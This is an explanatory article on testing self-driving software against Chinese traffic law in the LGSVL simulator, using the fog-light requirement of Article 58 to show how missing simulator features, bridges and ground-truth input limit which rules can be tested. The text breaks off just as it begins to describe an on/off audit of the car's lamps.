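# Testing self-driving cars against traffic law when the simulator lacks features such as fog lights

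## Background: how a simulator is used to test a car against traffic law

Developers of self-driving cars test the driving software in simulators, programs that create a virtual road, traffic and a car for the software to drive. Many of these tests check only that the car arrives without hitting anything. Some also check whether the car obeyed traffic law, which works only if the simulator includes the things the law mentions. For example, testing a rule about fog lights requires simulated fog and simulated fog lights.

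*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes an add-on of the same name that checks a self-driving car's plans and commands against Chinese traffic law while the car drives and corrects those that would break a rule. Article 58 of China's road traffic regulations requires fog lights in fog. The driving software leaves them off by default, so the add-on sent a command to turn them on. The command was correct but had no effect because the simulated car had no fog lights. The researchers had to list the rule among those they could not enforce.

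Developers use simulators partly because they can't produce conditions such as fog on demand on a public road. Rong, Shin and colleagues (2020), who introduced the simulator in this case in *LGSVL Simulator*, point out that simulation can produce rare conditions such as extreme weather, and can test dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into traffic, without putting real people at risk. They add that a simulator can reproduce a problem exactly, so that a developer can check whether a fix worked. In practice, however, the simulator behaved somewhat differently from run to run, so Sun and colleagues ran each REDriver experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

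### The parts of a test

The system under test is the automated driving system (ADS), the software and hardware that drives the car, which is called the ego vehicle. Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, is modular, and three of its modules matter here. The perception module uses readings from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to work out what is around the car. The motion planning module combines this with the map and the destination to produce a planned trajectory, typically hundreds of future positions, each with a speed, an acceleration, a steering angle and a gear. The control module turns the trajectory into commands such as braking or signalling. Fog lights are handled only at this last stage, and the planned trajectory has no data about lights, so it can't be used to tell whether they will be on.

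The simulator replaces the rest of the world. It computes weather, time of day and other traffic, generates the sensor readings, and models how the ego vehicle responds to commands. A program called the bridge passes messages between the ADS and the simulator. Rong and colleagues designed the exchange so that an ADS can send the simulator the same commands it would send to a real car, but this does not guarantee that the simulated car can carry out every command. A command that the simulated car does not carry out is called an ignored command.

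Testers sometimes leave out part of the ADS. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) did so in *LawBreaker*, whose test tool was later the source of REDriver's traffic rules. Apollo's perception was still under development, so on Baidu's recommendation they gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator. Their results therefore concern planning and control, and don't show whether Apollo's cameras would cope with fog.

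A scenario specifies the conditions for one test, including the map, the weather, the time, the movements of other vehicles and pedestrians, and where the ego vehicle starts and should end up. The ADS controls how it gets there. In one LawBreaker scenario, the ego vehicle has to cross a T-junction with traffic lights and four other vehicles. LawBreaker automatically varies the positions, speeds or weather in such scenarios and keeps the versions that bring the car closer to breaking a rule. Each run has 420 test cases.

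While a scenario runs, the test tool records the variables that the rules refer to, such as speed, degree of fog, or fog light on or off. The complete record is the trace. Sun and colleagues give a small example in REDriver, which they built from a planned trajectory rather than a finished drive. Part of it looks like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 7.01 | 6.13 | 5.44 | 5.09 | 3.89 |
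| Distance to stop line (m) | 44 | 30.66 | 19.17 | 8.15 | −0.75 |
| Traffic light | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Fog (0 to 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fog light | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The car slows but ends up three-quarters of a metre past the stop line while the light is red. The fog light row is unknown because control has not yet issued its commands.

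The last part is the test oracle, the check that turns a trace into a pass or a fail. Earlier tools had weak oracles. AV-Fuzzer, for instance, checked whether the car finished its journey without getting too close to other vehicles, so a car that ran red lights on an empty road would pass. Sun and colleagues used traffic law as the oracle and found that Apollo broke 14 Chinese traffic laws, and 173 of their test cases also ended in accidents.

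### Apollo and LGSVL

Sun and colleagues tested Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 with LawBreaker, then 6.0 and 7.0 with REDriver. Results vary by version. Apollo 6.0 broke more laws and caused more accidents than 5.0. The researchers attributed this to a deep learning model that had replaced hand-written rules in 6.0's decision-making and drove more aggressively.

Both projects used the simulator LGSVL, named after LG Silicon Valley Lab, which was later renamed LG Electronics America R&D Lab. The lab built it on Unity, a commercial game engine, and published the source code. LGSVL came with ready-made bridges to Apollo and to Autoware, the other widely used open-source ADS, whereas other open-source simulators usually took significant effort to connect, according to Rong and colleagues.

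LG suspended active development of its simulator on January 1, 2022, and announced that it planned no further releases or bug fixes that year. According to the minutes of a January 19 meeting of the Autoware Foundation (2022), which develops Autoware, LG's representatives said the company had moved the engineers to areas "more strategically important to LG's business". The source code stayed public, but the last release, 2021.3, needed an LG cloud service to load maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG undertook to make a reasonable effort to run that service until at least the end of June 2022 and had no plans to publish the service's code. Outside developers started *SORA SVL*, a local replacement for the cloud service, to keep the simulator available for research.

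REDriver nonetheless appeared in April 2024 with all its experiments in LGSVL. The likely reason is that the researchers wanted to replay scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law, and LawBreaker had generated those scenarios for Apollo running with LGSVL. Switching simulators would have required new bridges and maps, and probably a new set of violations to start from.

Sun and colleagues write that LGSVL "currently" does not support fog lights, but LG had stopped work on the simulator two years earlier, so no new version from LG was on the way. Anyone who wants fog lights has to add them to a copy of the code. LG's licence allows this for non-commercial use, and more than 500 copies already existed when LG stopped.

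### Article 58 and its formula

The rule comes from the *Implementing Regulations on the Law of the People's Republic of China* (2004), in which China's State Council detailed how to apply the country's Road Traffic Safety Law. The regulations took effect on 1 May 2004. The regulatory database ChemLinked lists a version of 7 October 2017 as in force, under the title *Regulation on the Implementation of the Road Traffic Safety Law* (2017).

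Article 58 of China's regulations implementing its Road Traffic Safety Law, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法实施条例* (2017), requires drivers to turn on headlights, outline lamps and rear position lamps at night where the road is unlit or badly lit, and whenever fog, rain, snow, dust or hail makes visibility low. A driver close behind another vehicle must not use high beam. In foggy weather, motor vehicles must have their fog lights and hazard flashers on.

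Only that shorter sentence is in the formula that REDriver uses as its example:

always( fog ≥ 0.5 → (fogLight and warningFlash) )

Here *fog* is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (the thickest the simulator offers). *fogLight* is true when the fog lights are on, and *warningFlash* is true when the hazard flashers are on. The arrow means "if … then", and "always" applies the condition to every moment of the trace. The formula therefore requires both sets of lamps to be on whenever the fog reaches 0.5. A car with its headlights off could satisfy this formula and still break Article 58.

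The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold. Article 58 refers to foggy weather without giving a threshold, so a tester has to choose one to get a pass or fail result. Article 81, however, requires drivers on expressways to use fog lights when visibility is below 200 metres, and hazard flashers as well when it is below 100 metres. LawBreaker's rule language includes visibility in metres, so a tester could write the expressway rule using these distances.

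China may soon change who is responsible when a self-driving car breaks traffic law. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in August that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had gone to the national legislature for its first reading. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling any violation that occurs while a car's autonomous driving function is active, including a failure to turn on required fog lights.

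The formula is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on variables over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", STL has operators for time:

- "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, or at every moment within a stated interval.
- "Eventually" requires it to hold at least once. The red-light rule uses this with a limit: if the light is red and the stop line is less than 2 metres ahead, a car that is not turning right must eventually, within three time steps, have a speed below 0.5, which in practice means that it has stopped.
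- "Until" links two conditions, with one holding at every moment up to the point where the other becomes true. LawBreaker uses it for junctions without traffic lights, where the car must stay stopped until no vehicle with priority is ahead.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually A" is shorthand for "true until A", and "always A" means "not A" never happens.

### The robustness value

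A plain pass or fail gives a tester little guidance, because a car that passes a speed test could have been crawling or driving just under the limit. With STL, the tester can compute a robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from breaking a rule.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the robustness value with a speed limit of 90 km/h, written always(speed < 90). At each moment, the margin is 90 minus the speed. The car in their example starts from rest, where the margin is 90, and reaches a top speed of 85, where the margin is 5. Because the rule must always hold, the robustness value is the smallest margin, 5. If the car's top speed had been 93, the value would have been −3. A negative value means that the car broke the rule, and REDriver treats zero as a violation too.

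Longer formulas follow from a few more conventions. "And" takes the smaller of two values, since both parts must hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the best moment in the way that "always" takes the worst. An "if … then" rule counts as satisfied when the "if" part is false or the "then" part is true, so at any moment the fog rule has the value

max( 0.5 − fog, min( fogLight, warningFlash ) )

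with a number standing for the state of each lamp. In the trace above the fog is 0.6 throughout, which makes the first term −0.1. The value can then be positive only if both lamps contribute a positive number. A lamp has no equivalent of driving at 85 in a 90 zone, so for this rule the robustness value adds little to a plain pass or fail.

The sign of this value has opposite meanings in the two papers. In LawBreaker, Sun and colleagues compute the value for a formula that describes the violation, because their tool searches for violations. Their example has a limit of 80 km/h and a top speed of 85 km/h, and its value is also 5, but here it means the car broke the limit by 5 km/h.

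### A missing feature and a badly modelled one

Rong and colleagues call LGSVL a high-fidelity simulator, which is a fair description of the features it models. It aims for photo-realistic scenes, and the parameters of its lidar models match those of particular commercial products. But it lacks fog lights, traffic lights with arrows and railway tracks. Fidelity is how closely a modelled feature behaves like the real one, so the term doesn't apply to these missing features.

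An inaccurate vehicle model and a missing feature call for different responses. LGSVL's developers describe its model of how the ego vehicle moves as basic, and a simulated car might well stop a few metres shorter than a real one. A tester can measure that error against a real car and allow for it, or connect a better model from another supplier, which LGSVL permits. When the simulator lacks a lamp, there is no error to measure, and every trace will lack data about that lamp however many runs the tester does.

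The fog rule involves both problems. LGSVL has fog that a tester can set, change and record, but it is unclear what a setting of 0.5 would look like through a windscreen, which is a problem of fidelity. LGSVL has no fog lights. The formula uses only whether the lamp is on, so a working switch, even without a beam of light, would have been enough for the simulated car to pass or fail this half of the rule based on its own behaviour.

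## Sorting traffic rules by whether a simulator can test them

A tester can find most missing features before running any drives by comparing each rule with what the test set-up can model and record. Sun and colleagues did this for all of China's implementing regulations when they developed LawBreaker, and judged that existing simulators could test 24 of the 60 rules that apply to a self-driving car.

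### The procedure

The first step is to split each article into single requirements, because a simulator may support one part of an article but not another. Article 58, for instance, has separate requirements for headlights, high beam and fog lights.

The tester then lists the variables in each requirement and marks each one as part of the condition or the response. In the fog rule, the degree of fog is the condition and the lamps are the response. The tester must be able to change the condition, and the ADS must be able to change the response.

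With that list in hand, the tester asks three questions about each rule:

1. Does it constrain the car? A rule about how pedestrians cross the road does not.
2. Can someone write it as a formula?
3. Can the set-up produce, change and record every variable in it?

A rule is testable if the answer to all three questions is yes. The questions come from LawBreaker's labels, but Sun and colleagues were less strict about the third, counting a rule as testable if it could "potentially" be tested in existing simulators.

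The second question rarely has a clear answer, since most traffic law leaves something to judgement. Article 38 lets a car that has passed the stop line continue on yellow, but doesn't say how soon it must start moving. Sun and colleagues set the limit at two time steps, which users can change. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, wrote formulas for part of the same regulations and took some of their numbers from recorded traffic. Drivers on Chinese expressways may not drive on a lane line, but every lane change crosses one, so Yu and colleagues allowed six seconds, which covered 99.92% of the lane changes in their recordings. A number obtained this way describes what drivers do, and a court might want a stricter one. For German motorway rules, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, restate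 each rule in precise ordinary language that a lawyer can check before they write any formula.

To answer the third question, a tester can't rely on the rule language's list of variables. LawBreaker's language has variables for arrow traffic lights and railway crossings, so a formula that mentions them is valid even though LGSVL has neither.

A feature in the simulated scene must also reach the ADS. *ViSTA* (2021), which also tested Apollo in LG's simulator, gave Apollo the true positions of objects, as Sun and colleagues did. That feed left out traffic cones, so Apollo drove straight through a construction zone. Apollo also passed a scenario about traffic signs without detecting the sign.

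Here is the fog rule worked through for Apollo in LGSVL. The left-hand column works for any rule, with one line for each variable.

| Step | Fog rule (part of Article 58) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | In fog, the fog lights and hazard flashers must be on |
| Does it constrain the car? | Yes |
| Can someone write it as a formula? | Yes, after choosing how much fog counts (here 0.5) |
| Condition: degree of fog | The tester can set it, and the trace records it |
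| Response: fog lights | The simulated car has none, so there is no state to record |
| Response: hazard flashers | Apollo has no interface for them, so there is no state to record |
| Result | Not testable |
| What would make it testable | Working switches for both sets of lamps, with their states in the trace |

The entries for the lamps come from two papers by Sun and colleagues, which give different reasons for the gap. LawBreaker notes in its list of variables that Apollo has no programming interface for fog lights or hazard flashers, whereas REDriver describes the missing fog lights as a limitation of LGSVL. Either gap is enough to make the rule untestable, so the difference does not affect the sorting.

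### How many of China's rules were testable

Sun and colleagues sorted the rules into three groups. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from their counts.

| Group | Constrain the car | Can be written formally | Testable | Testable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Vehicles | 40 | 37 | 21 | 52.5% |
| Highway | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 60 | 57 | 24 | 40% |

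The researchers were able to write down 95% of the rules, so that step was seldom the obstacle. The three testable general rules are the green, yellow and red light clauses of Article 38. The 21 vehicle rules cover matters such as lane changes, overtaking, speed limits, priority at junctions and turn signals.

The total of 24 is generous. It includes Article 58, despite the note about Apollo's missing interface, and LawBreaker later reported violations of that article. It also includes a clause of Article 62 about the horn, which the researchers list among the rules they tested but elsewhere mark as untestable for lack of map support. Without these two, the share falls to 22 of 60, or 37%.

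Testers may not need to drop all of Article 58, however. LawBreaker has variables for low and high beam, with no note about a missing interface, so a tester could probably check the headlights even though the fog lights can't be tested. LawBreaker has no variables for the article's outline lamps and rear position lamps, yet Sun and colleagues marked Article 58 as fully supported by their language.

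The share of rules a simulator can test also depends on how finely one divides the law. Yu and colleagues counted 49 articles in the regulations' chapter on road traffic, of which 25 concern driving a motor vehicle, and split those 25 into more than 90 clauses. Two teams could therefore report different percentages for the same simulator, so a percentage means little without the list of rules used to calculate it.

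### What blocked the other 36 rules

Articles 40 and 41 govern the arrow lights that LGSVL lacks. *ViSTA* nonetheless includes a test called "traffic light signal with arrows" in the same simulator. Apollo failed it, and the testers noted that the car detected a yellow light but did not move. This may be because Apollo received a colour but no arrow, though it is unclear from the note whether the simulated light had one.

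Article 43 covers railway crossings, which the simulator also lacks. Sun and colleagues say they could extend their language and test tool to cover such crossings.

A clause of Article 62 requires the doors and compartments to be closed while the car is moving. The gap here is in the ADS rather than the map, because Apollo has no sensor that detects whether a door is open.

Article 65 requires drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff, which the researchers found too vague to write as a formula. They found two clauses of Article 48 too vague as well, including one about priority on mountain roads. No simulator could make these three rules testable, because a tester would first have to decide what they require.

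Sun and colleagues also published a rule-by-rule table with a cause for each gap. Of the 19 rows that give a cause, 16 are marked "Lack Map Support", two "Vague" and one "Lack Sensors". Some rows cover several rules, but the number of rules for each cause can be worked out from the totals. Of the 36 untestable rules, three were too vague, one needed a door sensor, and the other 32 (89%) needed map content that was missing.

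The label "map support" is broad, covering arrow lights and flashing yellow lights as well as roads and tracks. It also covers all 12 highway rules, some of which look easy to test. Article 78 sets a speed range of 60 to 120 km/h on expressways, with higher minimums in some lanes, and Article 80 sets following distances. Testing these two rules requires only speeds, positions and lanes, so a map with a suitable expressway would probably be enough.

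No row lists a missing lamp as the cause. Even if Article 58 were moved to the untestable side, missing lamps would account for only one rule, compared with 32 for maps. A team that wants to test as many rules as possible should therefore start with its maps. Such work is feasible. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) describes an extension of the simulator MetaDrive that adds map data, automatic checks for violations, and traffic signs taken from a real-world database.

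The count gives every rule equal weight, but some rules may matter far more than others for a particular car. If a car will only drive on city streets, the 12 highway rules don't matter, and LawBreaker's share rises to 24 of 48, or half. If a car will drive in fog, adding a fog light switch to the simulator may be more useful than adding a railway line.

### Other rules written as formulas

Few other projects sort rules in this way. Sun and colleagues compared LawBreaker with five earlier methods for specifying traffic rules. AVUnit, which LawBreaker also uses as its scenario language, is the only one of the five for which they recorded whether a simulator could test the rules. None of the five could express Articles 57 to 59, which include the rules on turn signals and fog lights, so those rules would have been excluded before anyone checked whether a simulator could test them.

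Researchers who do use a simulator tend to choose rules that suit it. In *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala (2020) took a few right-of-way rules from California's driver handbook, such as yielding to whoever reached the junction first, and ran them in CARLA, another open-source simulator. These rules depend on where vehicles are and when they arrived, which any traffic simulator has to track. They were a sensible choice for a demonstration, but they don't show how much of the handbook CARLA could support.

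Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the junction rules of the UK Highway Code in a restricted form of English that software converts into the programming language Prolog. Simulated cars in CARLA or NetLogo, a simpler simulation tool, then consult the rules. One rule requires a vehicle to stop if it "sees stop sign" and a solid white line across the road. The researchers assume that the sensors supply such facts correctly, and treat how they do so as outside their project. A tester can't rely on that assumption, because they need to find where those facts are missing.

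A project can also avoid the problem by not using a simulator. The tool AVChecker, described in *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021), compares driving rules with the code of Apollo and Autoware.

### Gaps in recorded traffic

Some researchers run their formulas on recordings of real traffic, which include roads that a simulator may lack. Yu and colleagues used AD4CHE, a set of aerial recordings of congested Chinese highways, to check expressway rules on speed, following distance and lane lines (from Articles 78, 80 and 82). Sun and colleagues had marked all three articles as untestable in LGSVL. Because the recorded vehicles had human drivers, this kind of check shows whether a formula works but not how an ADS would behave.

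Lamp rules are harder to check in this way. Article 47 requires a driver who has overtaken another vehicle to turn on the right turn signal before moving back. Yu and colleagues quote this requirement, but their formula for the manoeuvre checks only the gaps to other vehicles and the time spent on the lane line. None of their variables describes a vehicle's lamps. Their data consist of sizes, positions, speeds, accelerations and headings, plus the state of the traffic lights in the junction recordings, called SIND. Rules about turn signals, headlights and hazard flashers cannot be checked with such data, just as they cannot be checked in a simulator without lamps. The researchers would have left out the fog rule anyway, because they limited their highway rules to good weather.

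Maierhofer and colleagues faced a different kind of gap when they checked more than 2,500 vehicles in highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. The recordings contained no ramps, so they left out the rule on making room for vehicles that join from a ramp and demonstrated it in a separate scenario. They kept the rule that drivers must leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in congestion, but every vehicle complied only because the situation never arose. Their formulas also have no variables for lamps, since they describe a vehicle by its position and motion.

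Testers who plan to use recordings can fill in the same worksheet. Since they cannot alter a recorded drive, they ask whether the recordings contain both the situation and a range of responses to it, instead of the question about changing a variable.

### Rules extracted by language models

Turning law into requirements is slow, and recent projects use language models to do it. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes one such project, TR2MTL, which uses models including GPT-4 to translate German traffic rules and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic.

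The prompt used to extract traffic rules can exclude lamp rules from the start. *SafeAuto* (2025) asked GPT-4o to extract only rules about listed manoeuvres, such as turning, stopping, overtaking and yielding, and to answer "None" if a passage had no advice about them. The list doesn't include lamps, so a passage that only required fog lights should produce "None". The share of rules counted as testable would then be too high, because the total would leave out rules the simulator can't test.

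Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to convert 20 rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into Prolog. The model first identified who must do what, then described the road scene the rule assumes, and then wrote the code. It got 15 of the 20 right, compared with 12 when it worked from the ordinary wording with examples. It often left vague terms undefined, such as a "safe distance" condition with no number. The researchers did not run the rules in a simulator, and some would need unusual features. For example, a tester could check the rule against cargo sticking out over the centre line only if the simulator models cargo.

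On a much larger scale, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. They labelled each provision with the kinds of scenario it applies to, using 227 labels for features such as road layout, weather and other traffic. Their system then derived requirements for 896 combinations of these labels, taken from a Chinese collection of driving scenarios. The researchers scored the requirements by how closely the text matched requirements written by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap in single words was 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do. These scores measure how well the system found the right behaviour in the law, not whether a simulated car could perform it.

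Jian and colleagues also monitored 20 self-driving systems on real roads with virtual traffic, and 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally. The monitor used the vehicles' trajectories, which would not show whether a lamp was on.

Only LawBreaker gives a rule-by-rule answer to the question in the last column below.

| Work | Rules covered | What the researchers ran or checked them on | Reports which rules a simulator can run? |
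|---|---|---|---|
| LawBreaker (Sun and colleagues) | 60 Chinese rules | Apollo in LGSVL | Yes, with causes |
| Karimi and Duggirala | A few Californian right-of-way rules | CARLA | No |
| Sartor and Wyner | UK junction rules | NetLogo or CARLA | No |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | German motorway rules | Mainly recorded traffic | No, but they name a rule the recordings could not cover |
| Yu and colleagues | Parts of six Chinese articles | Recorded traffic | No |
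| Zin and colleagues | 20 German rules | Expert review of the code | No |
| Jian and colleagues | 310 Chinese provisions | Text comparison and a field test | No |

Language models much stronger than GPT-4.1 are now available and would probably translate more of the rules correctly. Even a correct translation does not answer the third question, because the text of a law contains no information about what a simulator can do.

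A tester could still adapt parts of the two 2026 projects. Jian and colleagues treat a provision as applicable when the scenario has every label attached to that provision. If the tester replaced the scenario's labels with a list of everything the set-up can produce, change and record, the same check would show whether a rule is testable. The tester would first have to add the car's own lamps, doors and horn to the labels. Zin and colleagues gave their model a list of 60 existing terms and allowed it to invent more when none fitted. If the list contained only variables that the set-up supports, every invented term would mark a rule for a person to check.

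## Tracing a command from the driving software to the lamp

A list of variables shows what a test set-up should be able to do, but whether the fog lights come on in a particular drive depends on several programs passing information to one another. A fault in any of them can leave the lamps off. The two papers by Sun and colleagues give different accounts of where the fault lay when Apollo ran in LGSVL. The location matters for repairs, because adding a fog light to the simulated car achieves nothing if Apollo can't send the command to turn it on.

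### The chain for the fog rule

The table follows the fog rule from the fog in the scene to the entry in the trace.

| Link | What has to happen | What a break looks like in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The simulator produces fog | The trace shows no fog, so the rule never applies |
| Sensors | Camera images and lidar readings change with the fog | The trace shows fog, but saved camera images look clear |
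| Recognition | The ADS works out that it is in fog | Saved images show fog, but the ADS drives as it would in clear weather |
| Decision | The ADS decides to turn the lamps on | The ADS slows down for the fog, say, but its commands leave the lamps off |
| Command format | The ADS's command message has a field for the lamp | The commands never mention the lamp, whatever the weather |
| Bridge | The bridge passes that field to the simulator | The ADS sends "on", but the simulator receives nothing about the lamp |
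| Car model | The simulated car has the lamp and obeys the command | The simulator receives "on", but the car still reports "off" |
| Drawing | The lamp lights up where cameras and other road users can see it | The car reports "on", but images of it don't change |
| Log | The test tool records the lamp's state | The lamp is lit, but the trace shows "off" or nothing |

Most of these breaks look the same in the trace alone, with fog present and the fog light off. Sun and colleagues reran each of LawBreaker's violations at least three times to make sure it was reproducible, but rerunning a test doesn't tell the breaks apart, because a violation caused by a missing lamp also recurs every time. To tell them apart, a tester needs records of at least what the ADS sent, what the simulator received, and what the simulated car reported about itself.

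Conversely, if the test tool copies the lamp's state from the ADS's command, the trace will show the fog light on even though the simulated car has none.

Lamp commands may travel separately from steering and braking commands, so a car can drive normally even when the link to its lamps is broken. Autoware.Auto, a version of Autoware, has a separate message for hazard lights, the horn and other functions "not required for minimal collision-free driving". A test that checks only for collisions would probably not reveal a fault in that message.

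Some rules can be tested without the whole chain. The fog formula requires only a working switch, so the simulator needs to draw the lamps only if the tester also wants to know whether they help other road users. In LGSVL, those road users may not react to lamps at all. According to SVL Simulator's *Python API Guide*, written after LGSVL became SVL, a background vehicle that follows set waypoints ignores all traffic rules and doesn't try to avoid collisions.

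### Where the chain broke for Apollo in LGSVL

The scene link worked. A test script can set LGSVL's fog anywhere from 0 to 1 and read the value back.

LawBreaker bypassed the next two links by giving Apollo the true positions of objects, and REDriver bypassed them by assuming that its sensor data was accurate.

Sun and colleagues had REDriver, rather than Apollo, make the decision in two stages. REDriver first inserts a placeholder for each lamp at each time step of the plan, and accepts the plan if some combination of "on" and "off" would satisfy the rule. After Apollo's control module produces its commands, REDriver checks them against the rule and changes the lamp values from "off" to "on".

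The two papers conflict from this point on. If LawBreaker's note about Apollo's missing interface is right, the chain broke at the command format. But REDriver reports activating both sets of lamps "in the control commands" and blames the simulated car, which would put the break at the car model.

Both projects used Apollo 6.0, so a field introduced in a later version, such as 7.0, wouldn't explain the conflict between their accounts. REDriver may have added its own field, or the note in LawBreaker may have a narrower meaning than it appears to. Neither paper shows the message definition.

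LGSVL's documentation makes REDriver's account less certain. Its page *Sensor JSON Options* describes a CAN-bus sensor that reports the state of the simulated car, including a value called "Fog Light Status". The car may therefore have had a fog-light switch that Apollo's command never reached, in which case the fault was in the bridge. But the value could also have been permanently "off", with no lamp in the simulator.

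Another page of the documentation, *Simulator Messages*, shows that for Apollo 3.5 and later, the simulator receives a ControlCommand message from Apollo and sends back a Chassis message. The page doesn't list the fields in either message, so it doesn't show whether a lamp command would reach the simulator.

Sun and colleagues gave the turn-signal rules in Article 57 the same "Lack support" label as the fog rule. A missing lamp is a less likely explanation for the turn signals, because LGSVL's CAN-bus sensor also reports them and LawBreaker has no note about a missing interface for them. A bridge that dropped all lamp commands would explain both labels. This is weak evidence, since the researchers explained the label only for the fog lights.

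The papers and the documentation don't settle which link broke. Two checks of public code probably would:

- The definition of ControlCommand in the version of Apollo under test shows whether there is a field for fog lights. Lamps may sit inside another field, such as the one called "signal" in the Chassis message, so the tester should follow each field to its own definition.
- The part of LGSVL's code that converts ControlCommand shows which of those fields the simulator copies to the car.

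The repair depends on where the command is lost. If the field is missing, the tester has to add it to Apollo's message and to the simulator's copy of that message. If the bridge drops the field, the tester has to change the conversion code. The tester needs to add a lamp only if the car itself has none.

At least one ADS, Autoware, has a command for hazard flashers. Its page */control/command/hazard_lights_cmd*, last updated in January 2026, defines a command that turns them on or off. A tester using Autoware could therefore expect the command format not to block testing of the hazard-flasher half of the fog rule.

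### What ground-truth input removes

Ground truth is the simulator's own record of where everything is. Feeding it to the ADS in place of camera and lidar readings removes the sensor and recognition links and can make the results hard to interpret. *ViSTA* has the clearest examples. A team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore designed 50 test cases for a 2021 competition but could not run all of them, because the simulator or its maps lacked some features and the competition did not allow plugins.

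Apollo's failure in the construction zone doesn't show whether it would recognise a traffic cone on camera, because the feed didn't include the cones.

The opposite happened when a parked truck hid a pedestrian who was about to cross. The feed included the pedestrian despite the truck, so Apollo detected the person every time and passed the test. The testers could not tell whether Apollo had slowed down because the truck blocked the view or because the feed had given it the pedestrian's position, which a real car would not have had.

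The weather tests are the closest to the fog rule. A pedestrian walked along the middle of the road while the testers changed the time of day or set the worst weather available. Apollo failed in both conditions because it passed too close to the pedestrian. The testers found that neither the time of day nor the weather affected the result, since Apollo wasn't using its cameras.

Other results had similar problems:

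- Apollo stopped behind a bus and never overtook it. The testers did not know whether Apollo had any information about the bus stop.
- In the traffic-sign test, Apollo appeared to know only about signs marked on its own map.
- The light in the arrow test had no arrows and stayed yellow for a very long time, and the testers did not consider the test realistic.

The team listed 25 issues and attributed seven of them to ground-truth input or to the way the simulator and Apollo worked together. Over a quarter of the apparent ADS faults may therefore have come partly or wholly from the test set-up.

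The same difficulty affects one of LawBreaker's findings. Sun and colleagues reported that Apollo ignored heavy rain and fog and drove fast, breaking a clause of Article 46. But with ground-truth input, Apollo may have had no sign that the weather was bad. According to *Sensor JSON Options*, LGSVL's 3D ground-truth sensor labels each object as a car, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown, has a default maximum range of 100 metres, and has no weather setting. A car 90 metres away in thick fog would presumably appear in the feed just as it would on a clear day.

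Ground truth can still be useful. *ViSTA* points out that perfect perception let the team concentrate on how Apollo behaved. For the fog rule, a tester could reasonably give the ADS the degree of fog directly and check whether it turns on the lamps, as long as they report only that the ADS used its fog lights when told there was fog. To test whether the ADS can also recognize fog, the tester has to use the camera images or add realistic errors to the ground truth. The *ViSTA* team planned to try both.

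### When the documentation and the simulator disagree

Documentation alone can't show that a command works. *Simulator Messages* lists an Autoware message called lamp_cmd, "for controlling lights on vehicle", and states that the simulator receives the larger command message that contains it. In a ROS forum question, *How to use turn signals (SVL, Autoware AI)*, a user of LGSVL 2021.1 and Autoware AI 1.14.0 reported that they could drive the car, but that the turn signals did not respond when they sent that command. This is only one user's report, and the cause is unconfirmed and could be a mistake in their set-up.

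A second forum report, *How to change the selected gear in the LGSVL simulator* (guillermoherreraf, 2021), describes a program that sent commands to the simulated car. Throttle, brake and steering worked, but the car would not go into reverse, and the gear in its status report did not change. This too is a single report, although the one person who answered had met the same problem. He believed that it was a bug in the bridge to ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which is the messaging software that Autoware uses. He added that the copy of LGSVL supplied with Autoware used a different bridge and no longer had the bug.

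Both reports show that a car can respond to driving commands but not to other commands, and that a page listing a command is not enough evidence that the car will carry it out. Neither report involves Apollo, which uses a different bridge, so they don't explain the fog-light case.

The documentation can also be inconsistent. *Simulator Messages* links Apollo's ControlCommand to the Vehicle Control sensor in its table for older versions of Apollo, but to the CAN-bus sensor in the table for newer ones. According to *Sensor JSON Options*, a car needs the Vehicle Control sensor to receive commands from any ADS. A tester who relied on the newer table might leave out the Vehicle Control sensor, and the car would receive no commands from the ADS.

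Ignoring a command is sometimes correct. Autoware's documentation for turn indicators tells developers whose vehicle has none to "always ignore the command". It also requires an error report when the vehicle receives an unsupported or unknown command, but it isn't clear whether a valid command to a missing lamp counts as unsupported. The absence of an error message therefore doesn't show that the lamp came on.

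Autoware's hazard-light status shows whether the function is active, and stays the same while the bulbs blink. That suits the fog rule, which requires the flashers to be on, but it can't confirm that a bulb has lit. In one vehicle message documented by ROS, the fog-light value is 0 if the light is off, if the vehicle has no such light, or if its state is unknown. The same message has no separate value for hazard flashers. It shows them by setting both turn signals to 1, so a test tool has to infer the hazard state from those two values.

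### Auditing each lamp with an on/off test

Before connecting an ADS, a tester can check the second half of the chain, from the bridge to the log, by commanding each actuator on and off and seeing what changes. An actuator here is anything on the car that a command can operate, including lamps, the horn, wipers and gears as well as the throttle, brakes and steering.

In LGSVL, the audit could go as follows:

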